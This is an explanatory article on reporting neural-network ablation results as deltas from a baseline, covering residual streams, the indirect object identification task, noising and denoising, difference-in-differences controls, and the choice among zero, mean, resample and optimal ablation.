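# Measuring ablation effects as changes from a baseline

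## Ablation sweeps and why they are reported as differences

In an ablation sweep, an experimenter disables one part of a trained neural network, runs the network on some input, records the output and restores the part, then does the same for every other part of that kind. The delta form of the sweep reports each result as the output with the part disabled minus the output of the intact network on the same input. Ablation sweeps are used mostly in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour.

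*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) distinguishes two uses of "ablation" in machine learning. In the looser use, many authors run an "ablation study" to justify a design by showing that a module they added improves a benchmark score. In the sense that matters for interpretability, which is borrowed from neuroscience, researchers disable parts of a finished network to learn what those parts do.

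### Components, the residual stream and logits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each attention block consists of several attention heads that operate in parallel. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, is still a popular test model because it is tiny by present standards. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

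Neither kind of block overwrites the vector it receives. It adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name "residual stream" for the running total, which at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. With z for the stream, a for the output of the attention block and m for the output of the MLP, layer l performs the update

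z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Elhage and colleagues show that the output of an attention block is also a sum, made up of what each head would add on its own. To disable a component, the experimenter therefore replaces one term of a sum and leaves the model's weights unchanged, although every later component then reads a changed total and may respond to it.

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix to produce one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit carries little information by itself. The difference between two logits is more informative because it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. If the difference is 3, one token is about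 20 times as probable as the other. The most common score in this literature is therefore the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. It is positive when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong one.

### The indirect object identification task

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name above the wrong one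 99.3% of the time.

That does not mean it nearly always produced the right name. Its mean probability for the right name was 49%, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies the prompts where GPT-2 small fails at the same task, reports 79.7% accuracy, presumably because plain accuracy also counts a prompt as failed when a third word is the most likely.

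Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Early heads detect that one name has occurred twice, and heads in the middle layers pass this on, steering later heads away from John. The name mover heads perform the final step. The three main ones are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). At the end of the prompt, they attend mainly to "Mary", with an average attention probability of 0.59, and copy the name into the residual stream, which raises its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers computed what each would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head.

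Heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead lower the logit of the name they attend to, which reduces Mary's lead. A sweep over this model therefore has to allow for components whose removal improves the score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from incurring a high loss when it is confident and wrong, but they did not test the idea.

### Ablating one component at a time

Ablating a component means replacing its output during a run with a value that does not carry what the component computed for that input, such as zeros, an average over many inputs, or its output on another input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, lists "knockout" as a synonym. A sweep repeats the same ablation for every component of one kind. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) place the sweep at the exploratory stage of an investigation, when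 researchers do not yet know which parts of a model are involved in a task and are looking for parts that might be. For each prompt, a sweep over the attention heads of GPT-2 small takes 144 ablated runs and one run of the unmodified model.

The unmodified run supplies the baseline. For a component c, an input x and an output measure m, the delta is

Δ(c, x) = m(model with c ablated, x) − m(unmodified model, x)

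If m is the logit difference, a negative delta means that ablating c lowered the correct answer's logit relative to the incorrect one's, so c had been supporting the correct answer, while a positive delta means that c had been working against it. "A drop of 3" is a delta of −3.0. When authors subtract in the other order, readers have to flip the sign before comparing those numbers with these.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of ablating a component by subtracting a logit's value in the unmodified run from its value in the ablated run. They used the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first, measured relative to the average of all logits. They did this for every attention block and MLP in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. Their plots show one faint line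 per prompt across the layers, with the average drawn over them.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, subtract in the same order, but the sign of their deltas has the opposite meaning. Their output measure is a loss that grows as the ablated model's predictions move away from those of the full model, so a positive delta means damage. Interpreting the sign of a delta requires knowing whether a high value of m is good or bad.

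### Two prompts and three layers

To illustrate the subtraction, suppose an experimenter runs a three-layer model on two IOI prompts, A and B. The unmodified model has a logit difference of 6.0 on A and 1.0 on B. The experimenter then ablates each layer in turn.

| Run | A: logit difference | A: delta | B: logit difference | B: delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 6.0 | | 1.0 | |
| Layer 1 ablated | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
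| Layer 2 ablated | 3.0 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −2.8 |
| Layer 3 ablated | 6.2 | +0.2 | 1.1 | +0.1 |

Prompt A is easier than prompt B, so its logit difference is well above B's in every row. Someone who pooled the ablated outputs without their baselines could conclude that layer 1 matters more than layer 2, since ablating layer 1 on B leaves a logit difference of 0.6 and ablating layer 2 on A leaves 3.0. The deltas avoid this confusion by measuring each change from the prompt's own baseline. On both prompts, layer 2 strongly supports the correct answer, layer 1 supports it a little, and layer 3 works slightly against it.

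Subtracting the baseline makes ablation effects easier to compare across prompts. The two outputs for layer 2 differ by 4.8, and nearly all of that gap was present before ablation, whereas the two deltas differ by 0.2. The deltas can therefore show whether a layer behaves consistently, which the raw outputs hardly show. They also make it easier to compare components tested on different prompts, though only if the prompts require the same kind of work. Within a single prompt, subtraction doesn't change the order of the layers, because it takes the same constant from every row. It also doesn't change the order of the averages when every layer has run on the same set of prompts.

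This depends on prompt difficulty being an additive term in the score. If ablating a layer instead always halved the logit difference, its deltas would be −3.0 on A and −0.5 on B, and a reader who took them at face value would conclude that the layer matters for easy prompts and barely matters for hard ones. Heimersheim and Nanda give a reason to expect additive effects in transformers. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference corresponds to one direction in that stream (apart from the final normalisation), so a component can easily shift the logit difference by a fixed amount but cannot easily multiply it. Their example is a hypothetical component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. It shifts the logit difference by 1 in favour of Mary on every prompt, however large the difference already was. They also grant that the argument fails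 where a component's output depends on the logit difference already in the stream, so whether deltas carry over from one prompt to another needs to be checked in the data.

### What the subtraction throws away

Layer 2 has almost the same delta on both prompts, but ablating it reverses the model's answer only on B. On A the logit difference falls from 6.0 to 3.0, and "Mary" is still about 20 times as probable as "John". On B it falls from 1.0 to −1.8, and "John" becomes about six times as probable as "Mary". Readers therefore need the baseline as well as the delta to tell whether the answer was reversed. Averaging over prompts can also hide a reversal. Here the mean baseline is 3.5 and the mean delta for layer 2 is −2.9, so the mean logit difference after ablation is 0.6, which is still positive although the model fails on one of the two prompts.

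Anyone who publishes deltas should include an extra column with the baseline level, for each prompt where possible, so that readers can add the two to recover the ablated output.

The baseline score also shows how much performance an ablation could remove. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a very small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders and then silenced its neurons one at a time. The intact network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a human player. A drop of 100 points would remove more than half of this network's margin over random play, but only a small part of a human-level player's. Most single lesions had a negligible effect, but two input neurons were critical, and silencing either of two others raised the score.

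### From lesion studies to language models

The logic is older than neural networks. In the 1820s the French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and observed what the animals could no longer do. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts that animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance. In the 1860s Paul Broca linked the loss of speech in a patient known as "Tan" to damage in the left frontal lobe. Neurologists later added a stricter test, in which damage to one area should impair function A and spare function B, and damage to a second area should do the opposite. Bell and Bultitude (2018) describe this test in *Methods matter*, their review of lesion techniques.

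Every such inference compares a damaged brain with an intact one, but *Structure–function relationships across scales* notes that data from before a patient's lesion are often unavailable. Tan, for example, had suffered from epilepsy since youth and had shown worsening neurological symptoms for 11 years before he died, according to *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, so nobody could say what his speech would have been like with only the frontal damage. Researchers therefore have to use control groups, whose members differ from the patient in age, health and history. In animal experiments, as Bell and Bultitude point out, the experimenter chooses the place and time of the lesion and can test the same animal repeatedly. Even then, the brain may reorganise itself between the injury and the test.

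An artificial network has neither problem. Its weights stay fixed during the experiment, and the experimenter can run the intact model on the very input that the ablated model received. The baseline is then an exact measurement of the same system, where a neurologist would have an estimate from other people. (A network can still compensate within a single run, when later components offset the loss of an earlier one, which researchers call self-repair.)

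*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes studies from the late 1980s that damaged artificial networks for a more general purpose. Their main finding was graceful degradation, meaning that performance declined gradually as the damage grew, much as it does in brains. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, disabled its hidden units one by one and compared each result with the undamaged network's baseline accuracy of 94.6%. Disabling a unit in the first hidden layer lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 44.5 percentage points. Disabling one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but made the network better at recognising the digit 5, which the overall figure does not show.

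The same procedure now goes by several names in language models. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats lesion studies and the ablations of mechanistic interpretability as one type of intervention, and McGrath and colleagues also note the parallel with neuroscience. The subtraction has no settled name. Li and Janson call their version the "ablation loss gap", McGrath and colleagues write Δ with the subscript "ablate", and Wang and colleagues refer to a drop in logit difference. "Delta variant" describes this way of reporting a sweep and is unlikely to appear in the literature as the name of a method.

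## Choosing the run to subtract

A delta of −3.0 has no definite meaning until the reader knows which run supplied the starting value. If it was the unmodified model on the same input, the delta answers the question of what the model loses on that input without the component. A researcher who asks instead whether a component can bring a behaviour back has to start from a run in which the behaviour is absent, usually the run on a corrupted input. To find out whether an effect has anything to do with the behaviour in particular, researchers also subtract what the same ablation does in a control condition, where nothing induces the behaviour. (Other baselines serve narrower purposes, such as a run with other components already removed or a run with a random disturbance of the same size.)

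### The intact run

The intact run should differ from the ablated run only in the ablation, so the model as released is sometimes the wrong baseline. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, ablated features found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a vector from the residual stream as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original, so inserting the autoencoder changes the model's output even when no feature is ablated. Hardy and Padó therefore used a baseline run with the autoencoder in place and no features ablated. If they had subtracted the run of the released model, every delta would have included the autoencoder's error.

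Some scores look like deltas but don't subtract a baseline run. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, searched for attention heads that control, for example, whether a model answers in verse or in prose. They ran the model on a prompt asking for prose, replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt asking for verse, and subtracted the log-probability of the prose answer from that of the verse answer. Both terms come from the same patched run, so a head with no influence gets the same score as the unpatched model. That score should be well below zero because the model itself gave the prose answer to that prompt. Omitting the baseline doesn't change the ranking of the heads, which is what the researchers needed, because every head ran on the same prompts.

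### Noising and denoising

Both procedures use a clean prompt and a corrupted one. In the IOI task, the clean prompt could end with "John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", and the corrupted prompt could end with "Mary gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "John".

In noising, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and saves the output of component c, then runs the clean prompt and overwrites c's output with the saved one. In denoising, the experimenter saves c's output on the clean prompt and puts it into the run on the corrupted prompt. With m for the output measure, as before, the deltas are

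noising: m(clean run with c's corrupted output) − m(clean run)

denoising: m(corrupted run with c's clean output) − m(corrupted run)

Noising is a form of ablation, and its baseline is the intact run. Denoising adds information, so its baseline has to be a run that lacks that information. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of which activations are necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of which are sufficient to restore it. They warn that the results are not symmetric, because components can depend on one another or substitute for one another.

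In both procedures, the run to subtract is the one that receives the foreign activation, which Heimersheim and Nanda call the destination. This rule is safer than relying on the labels "clean" and "corrupted", which different researchers attach to different runs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers by human preference, labels the preferred answer "clean" for noising and swaps the labels for denoising, so "clean" means the destination in both cases. The library also subtracts the patched run from the clean one, so its signs need reversing. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) denoises each of its 160 prompt pairs twice, swapping the labels the second time, and notes that this gives the same result as noising and denoising with the labels fixed.

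The wrong baseline can make a helpful component look harmful. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run and −4.0 in the corrupted run. Patching one head's clean output into the corrupted run raises it to −1.0, so the head restored +3.0 relative to the corrupted run. Subtracting the clean run instead gives −5.0, which is the amount still missing.

Many researchers divide the delta by the gap between the two unpatched runs. *Temporal Preference Concepts* uses

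(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

so that 0 stands for the corrupted baseline and 1 for full recovery. The head above would score 3/8, or 0.375. When *reward-lens* normalises its noising results, however, a score of 1.0 means that patching the component has wiped out the preference entirely. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of how language models solve small logic problems, also calibrates its noising scores so that values near 1 indicate a strong effect. The number 1 can thus stand for complete recovery or complete loss, depending on the baseline.

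*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) scores every block by both noising and denoising. The model reads an image of a galaxy together with brightness measurements, and the corrupted run swaps in an image of a different galaxy. R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, is 0.931 in the clean run and −0.127 in the corrupted run, so a block that accounts for half of the gap would move R² by about 0.53. Noising and denoising give the same result for block 1 but different results for later blocks, so a full description of the later blocks needs both scores.

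A negative R² means that the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. The corruption pushes the model towards wrong answers rather than only removing information, and the same is true of the IOI pair above, where the corrupted run favours "John" by 4.0. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that denoising deltas from such a baseline can be false positives. A patch that only damages the model lowers its confidence in the wrong answer, so the logit difference rises towards zero although the patch has restored nothing. They advise checking the two answers separately. If the probability of "Mary" has not risen, the +3.0 is probably due to damage.

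The pair of prompts also limits which components a delta can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can reveal components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that determine that the answer is a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

### The difference of differences

Ablating a component can change the output for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. For example, a component that makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question will look important for every behaviour measured by how often the model answers "yes". Repeating the ablation in a control condition shows how much of the effect is general.

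Suppose that ablating c shifts the measure by g in every condition, and by a further s only when the behaviour is induced. The delta is then g + s in the induced condition and g in the control. Subtracting one from the other leaves the specific part:

D(c) = [m(ablated, induced) − m(intact, induced)] − [m(ablated, control) − m(intact, control)] = s

Economists know this calculation as difference-in-differences. The same four terms in another order give

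D(c) = [m(ablated, induced) − m(ablated, control)] − [m(intact, induced) − m(intact, control)]

so D is also the change in the gap between the two conditions, that is, in how well the model tells them apart.

In this invented example, a model reads a paragraph and answers whether it contains a spelling mistake. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers and the changes in percentage points.

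| Run | Mistake: "yes" | Delta | No mistake: "yes" | Delta | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70% | | 55% | | |
| X ablated | 45% | −25 | 30% | −25 | 0 |
| Y ablated | 58% | −12 | 54% | −1 | −11 |

The intact model outputs "yes" 15 points more often when a paragraph contains a mistake than when it doesn't. Y accounts for most of this gap, which shrinks to 4 points when Y is removed but stays at 15 when X is removed. X only makes the model more likely to output "yes" on both kinds of paragraph. The plain delta on paragraphs with a mistake includes that general effect, so it is about twice as large for X as for Y.

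The derivation assumes that the general shift g is the same size in both conditions, which is often false for percentages near 0 or 100. If the intact model had said "yes" to only 2% of the correct paragraphs, and removing a component cut the odds of "yes" by the same factor in both conditions, one rate would fall from 70% to 45% and the other from 2% to 0.7%. D would then be about −24 points, and a general push towards "yes" would be mistaken for a specific ability, but D would be zero if measured in log-odds.

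### What to use as the control

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used a different task as the control. GPT-2 small had to complete a repeated sequence of four words. On prompts not used to choose the heads, ablating each of the five most influential heads individually lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 nats (units of natural logarithm). The same ablations lowered the log-probability of correct answers to addition problems by 0.273 nats, so about two thirds of the drop was not specific to copying. The difference, D, is −0.139, and about 8% of random sets of five heads gave a D at least as negative. In a larger rerun, D shrank to −0.056, and 27% of random sets matched or exceeded that effect. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the selected heads did pass the test.

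Arithmetic is an awkward control here, though. GPT-2 small answered none of the problems correctly, and its baseline mean log-probability was −7.44, compared with −0.83 for copying. There is little reason to expect general damage to shift two such different baselines by the same amount.

Closely matched inputs make that assumption easier to defend. Hardy and Padó used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, which makes one of them ungrammatical, and ablated features that respond more strongly to the ungrammatical version. If these features detect grammatical errors, ablating them should make the ungrammatical sentences more probable without changing the probability of the grammatical ones. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the ablation raised the log-likelihood by 0.263 for ungrammatical sentences and by 0.229 for grammatical ones, so D is only 0.034.

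Hardy and Padó report both deltas, but they score a preferential effect by subtracting the log-likelihood of the grammatical sentence from that of the ungrammatical one, both after ablation. This score includes any gap the intact model already had. For sentences that test words such as "any" and "ever", the two deltas are 0.247 and 0.170, so D is only 0.08, but the score is +3.90 because it includes the intact model's gap of 3.82. Hardy and Padó also compare the score with the same score for randomly chosen features, which removes this constant. However, they also require the score to be positive, and the constant still affects that test. Subject–verb agreement fails it with a score of −0.121, even though the ablation moved the gap slightly in the predicted direction.

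Another option is a baseline run that keeps the intervention but changes the question. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. This is an addition rather than an ablation, but it raises the same concern about a general bias towards "yes". When the prompt stated that concepts are injected into activations and explained how a model might detect this, the probability of "yes" rose by 39.1 percentage points. On plain factual questions it moved by less than 0.2 points, but those answers started near 0% or 100%, where a moderate bias barely shows. Questions that the model often gets wrong are a harder test. They shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than the question about injection, so some general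 effect remains possible. *Value Entanglement* (2026) includes a similar check in its statistics, counting an ablation effect only if it differs both from the model's behaviour before the intervention and from the change in control attributes.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) kept the task fixed and varied what they ablated. For each of six tasks, they identified a circuit, the set of components that appear to be responsible for the task. They then compared the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated with the average loss when another task's circuit is ablated. The intact accuracy cancels because it enters both losses, so only the ablated runs affect the result. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points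 more with a second method of finding circuits. For most tasks, ablating the circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set of components of the same size, so a plain delta would have made the circuit look essential to that task in particular. But the circuits of different tasks consist largely of the same MLP blocks.

### A sweep with a steered and an unsteered baseline

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies both noising and denoising, layer by layer, to a model's ability to report that someone has interfered with its activations. The researchers build a vector for a concept such as "bread" by taking the model's activation on a prompt about bread and subtracting its average activation on prompts about 100 unrelated words. They add four times this vector to the residual stream at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B, an open-weights Google model with 62 layers. In the prompt,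 they tell the model that half of the trials contain an injected thought and ask whether it detects one. The steered run includes the vector, and the unsteered run uses the same prompt without it.

Generating and judging full answers for every layer and concept would have been expensive, so the researchers estimated the detection rate from the probabilities of the answer's first token. Earlier trials, 100 for each of 500 concepts, had shown how often an answer opening with a given token went on to report an injection. With p(t) for the probability of token t and r(t) for that frequency, the estimate is

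P(detection) ≈ Σ p(t) · r(t)

summed over the vocabulary. One forward pass is enough to compute it. The estimate does rely on r(t) staying the same after an ablation, although an ablated model might open with the same word and continue differently.

In the noising direction, the researchers replaced the output of one MLP or attention block after the injection with its average from unsteered runs. Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output lowered detection the most, from the steered baseline of 39.0% to 24.2%, a change of −14.8 percentage points. Because the unsteered rate is close to zero, this is more than a third of the distance between the two baselines. Ablating whole attention blocks had minimal effects. In the denoising direction, the same MLP was the only component whose steered activations significantly raised detection when patched into the unsteered run. Ablating it also produced the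 largest drop when the researchers injected the vector at layer 29. The agreement between the two directions strengthens the result, because damage to the model could lower detection in the steered run but is unlikely to make the model report an injection that never happened.

The design also covers part of the control condition. In an unsteered run, the same ablation would replace the MLP's output with its own unsteered average and change very little, so the difference of differences should be close to the plain delta of −14.8. If the MLP pushes the model towards "yes" or "no" in every trial, the average preserves that push, whereas replacing the output with zeros would remove it. The sweep doesn't show whether an injection makes the MLP push the model towards "yes" whatever the question is. Ablating the MLP on control questions like those of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues would test that.

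The base model, Gemma3-27B before it is trained as an assistant, shows no such localisation. Neither ablating nor patching any single component had a meaningful effect. The base model reports an injection about as often in unsteered runs as in steered ones, so its two baselines nearly coincide and there is almost no difference between them to attribute to any component. We would therefore expect no single component to matter, and this result alone doesn't show whether the base model's layer 45 already has some of the machinery.

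## Choosing what replaces the ablated component

The size of a delta depends on the value that replaces the component's output. Li and Janson ablated every attention head and MLP of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the IOI task, using six replacements. The average damage per component ranged from 0.0035 to 0.0584, a factor of about 17, although the model, prompts and output measure stayed the same.

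Setting a component's output to zero is also a choice of replacement value. Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component, so it may affect later layers as any other unusual value would.

### Four replacements and what they keep

Let A(x) be the component's output on prompt x. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a set of reference prompts, μ, and the deviation from that average, δ(x):

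A(x) = μ + δ(x)

The four common replacements treat these two parts differently.

| Replacement | Value written instead of A(x) | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean | μ = E[A(X)] | The part common to the reference prompts |
| Resample | A(x′) = μ + δ(x′), with x′ a random other prompt | The common part, with another prompt's deviation added |
| Optimal | a* = the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] | Nothing specific to the prompt; a* can differ from μ |

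In the last row, M(X) is the intact model's output, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is a loss that grows with the difference between the two outputs. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson, who proposed optimal ablation, start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions whose correct answer is always "yes", and we measure the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". One component adds 3.5 to this difference on prompt P and 2.5 on prompt Q, and its output doesn't affect any later component.

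| Replacement | Delta on P | Delta on Q | Average delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3.5 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| Mean (3.0) | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Resample (the other prompt's value) | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |

The component pushes towards "yes" on both prompts, yet its average delta is −3.0 under zero ablation and 0 under mean and resample ablation. The latter two leave the constant push of 3.0 in place, and the remaining deltas on the two prompts cancel out. Optimal ablation with a squared-error loss would also use 3.0 as the replacement. In the IOI task, by contrast, the correct name changes from prompt to prompt, so the average output of a name mover head should favour no particular name, and mean ablation should remove most of what the head contributes.

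The choice of reference prompts affects how much of the component's behavior the mean retains. If the prompts all follow one sentence template, the mean retains whatever the component does for that template, whereas a mean over varied text retains less. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 IOI prompts, separately for each token position. The prompts differ in length, so the mean at the last position of the longest prompt would have come from that prompt alone and identified it. Li and Janson avoided this by averaging the later positions together.

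If x′ is a corrupted copy of x, resampling becomes noising, which Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation. Other researchers use "resample ablation" for this case too, so readers need to check which prompts supplied the replacement values.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed a task without a given component. They take "without" to mean that the component's replacement must carry no information about the current prompt, and they call any method that meets this condition a total ablation. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total ablations, but counterfactual ablation is not, because the corrupted prompt usually shares most of its words with the original.

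A total ablation deletes information that later layers need, and it may also give them a misleading value, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The value might belong to a different prompt, so that the model responds as if it had been given that prompt. It might also conflict with the remaining components' outputs and produce activations that never occurred in training.

Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs, x and x′, that relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the model lost that information, it should assign 50% to each label, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output for x′ while the model processes x, the model assigns a probability of 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The same information is missing in both cases, so the additional loss comes from spoofing.

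Li and Janson measure damage with the ablation loss gap:

gap = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] − E[L(M(X), M(X))]

Here L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The second term, the baseline, is zero because it compares the intact model's predictions with themselves. The gap therefore can't be negative, and it counts every change in the predictions as damage, even a change towards the correct answer.

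Optimal ablation gives the smallest gap of any total ablation. Let g(a) be the gap when the experimenter replaces the component's value with the same value a on every prompt. Optimal ablation uses the value a* that minimizes g. Zero and mean ablation also use a single constant, so their gaps can't be smaller than g(a*). A method that draws a at random, independently of the prompt, has a gap equal to the average of g(a) over the draws, and that average can't be smaller than the minimum, g(a*).

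Li and Janson's results for GPT-2 small show how large the difference is. The "counterfactual mean" is the component's average output over corrupted prompts.

| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
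| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation provably has a smaller gap than zero, mean or resample ablation, so only the size of the reduction is an empirical finding. For the median component, replacing the mean with the optimal constant removes about two thirds of the mean-ablation gap. The optimal-ablation gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual-ablation gap for the median component but only about 12% of it on average, so the two must differ most for the components with the largest gaps.

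### Does the minimum measure importance?

Li and Janson argue that any gap above the minimum is due entirely to spoofing. The optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than zero or the mean does, so lost information can't explain why those replacements do more harm. This argument is sound given their definition of a total ablation, and it is a good reason not to interpret a large zero-ablation delta as the value of what the component computed.

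The minimum isn't a pure measure of deletion either. Some components may always send a strong signal about the prompt, in which case no constant is neutral and even a* gives later layers somewhat misleading input. Li and Janson acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that when researchers use optimal ablation to find circuits, a fitted constant may cause the opposite error by activating mechanisms that the intact model did not use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since idle mechanisms would waste capacity. Self-repair weakens that argument, because it shows that later components can take over work they were not doing before.

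A more basic difficulty is that the optimal gap leaves out constant contributions. In the yes-or-no example, a component that added exactly 3.0 on every prompt would have an optimal gap of zero, because a* would reproduce its output. Yet anyone who deleted the component from the model would lose that 3.0 unless they added the constant back. The optimal gap estimates how much the component's response to the particular prompt is worth on the chosen set of prompts. That is narrower than importance in general, which Li and Janson say they do not define precisely.

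Li and Janson's experiments give useful support for optimal ablation, but how much depends partly on what one already accepts. Optimal ablation comes closest to ranking components as counterfactual ablation does, and they regard counterfactual ablation as the best earlier method where suitable prompt pairs exist. They also tested circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand, by ablating everything else. With optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had a gap 29% lower than the hand-made circuit's on IOI and 42% lower on a year-comparison task. With the other replacements, the best circuits had gaps 70 to 85% lower while using fewer connections. This result favours optimal ablation much more if the hand-made circuits are close to correct, since that would mean spoofing had inflated their gaps under the older methods.

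### How much the choice has changed results

An early comparison found little difference between mean and resampling ablation. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied an attention head in Pythia-1.4B that helps the model continue ordered sequences, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". They ablated it on 128 passages of ordinary text and sorted the resulting increases in loss by the kind of prediction affected. When every later component could change in response, continuing a sequence accounted for 27% of the increase under mean ablation and 30% under resampling. When they counted only the head's direct contribution to the output, the shares were 38.2% and 33%.

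These figures agree on what the head does, but they don't measure the size of its effect. One replacement could double every increase in loss and leave all the shares unchanged.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found much greater sensitivity to the ablation method when they ablated everything outside a circuit. Faithfulness here is the percentage of the intact model's logit difference that the remaining circuit reproduces. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% for their IOI circuit, using means over corrupted prompts as replacements. Miller and colleagues obtained lower scores with resampling than with means, and lower scores again when they ablated every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. Replacing individual connections rather than whole components raised the scores, in one version to a median well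 above 100%. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

Miller and colleagues found the cause of one such disagreement in a tiny transformer. They knew that its weights implement a program that outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces that information with an identical copy, so the connection appears unnecessary, while zero ablation removes the information and the program fails. Three automatic methods for finding circuits, all based on resampling, failed to recover the full circuit defined by zero ablation but perfectly recovered the one defined by resampling. They conclude that the choice of replacement partly defines the task. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation to researchers who want to include the mechanism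 that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to those interested only in which name it outputs.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), standardises the choice of replacement. It evaluates every circuit with counterfactual ablation and fixes the corrupted partner of each prompt, so that components only take values that a real input would produce. It uses mean and optimal ablation only as alternative ways to find circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, one gradient-based search method scored 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. The best possible score is 0, and random circuits score 0.75.

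Mueller and colleagues expected this result because the search and the evaluation used the same replacement. Their test on a model trained to contain a known circuit avoids that bias, and the order reversed slightly. On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery, the method scored 0.78 with means, 0.77 with optimal constants and 0.73 with counterfactual values. A good score on the benchmark is therefore evidence of how well a method works with one replacement. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) repeats the benchmark with zeros, and gradient-based methods that had performed strongly with counterfactual values did much worse.

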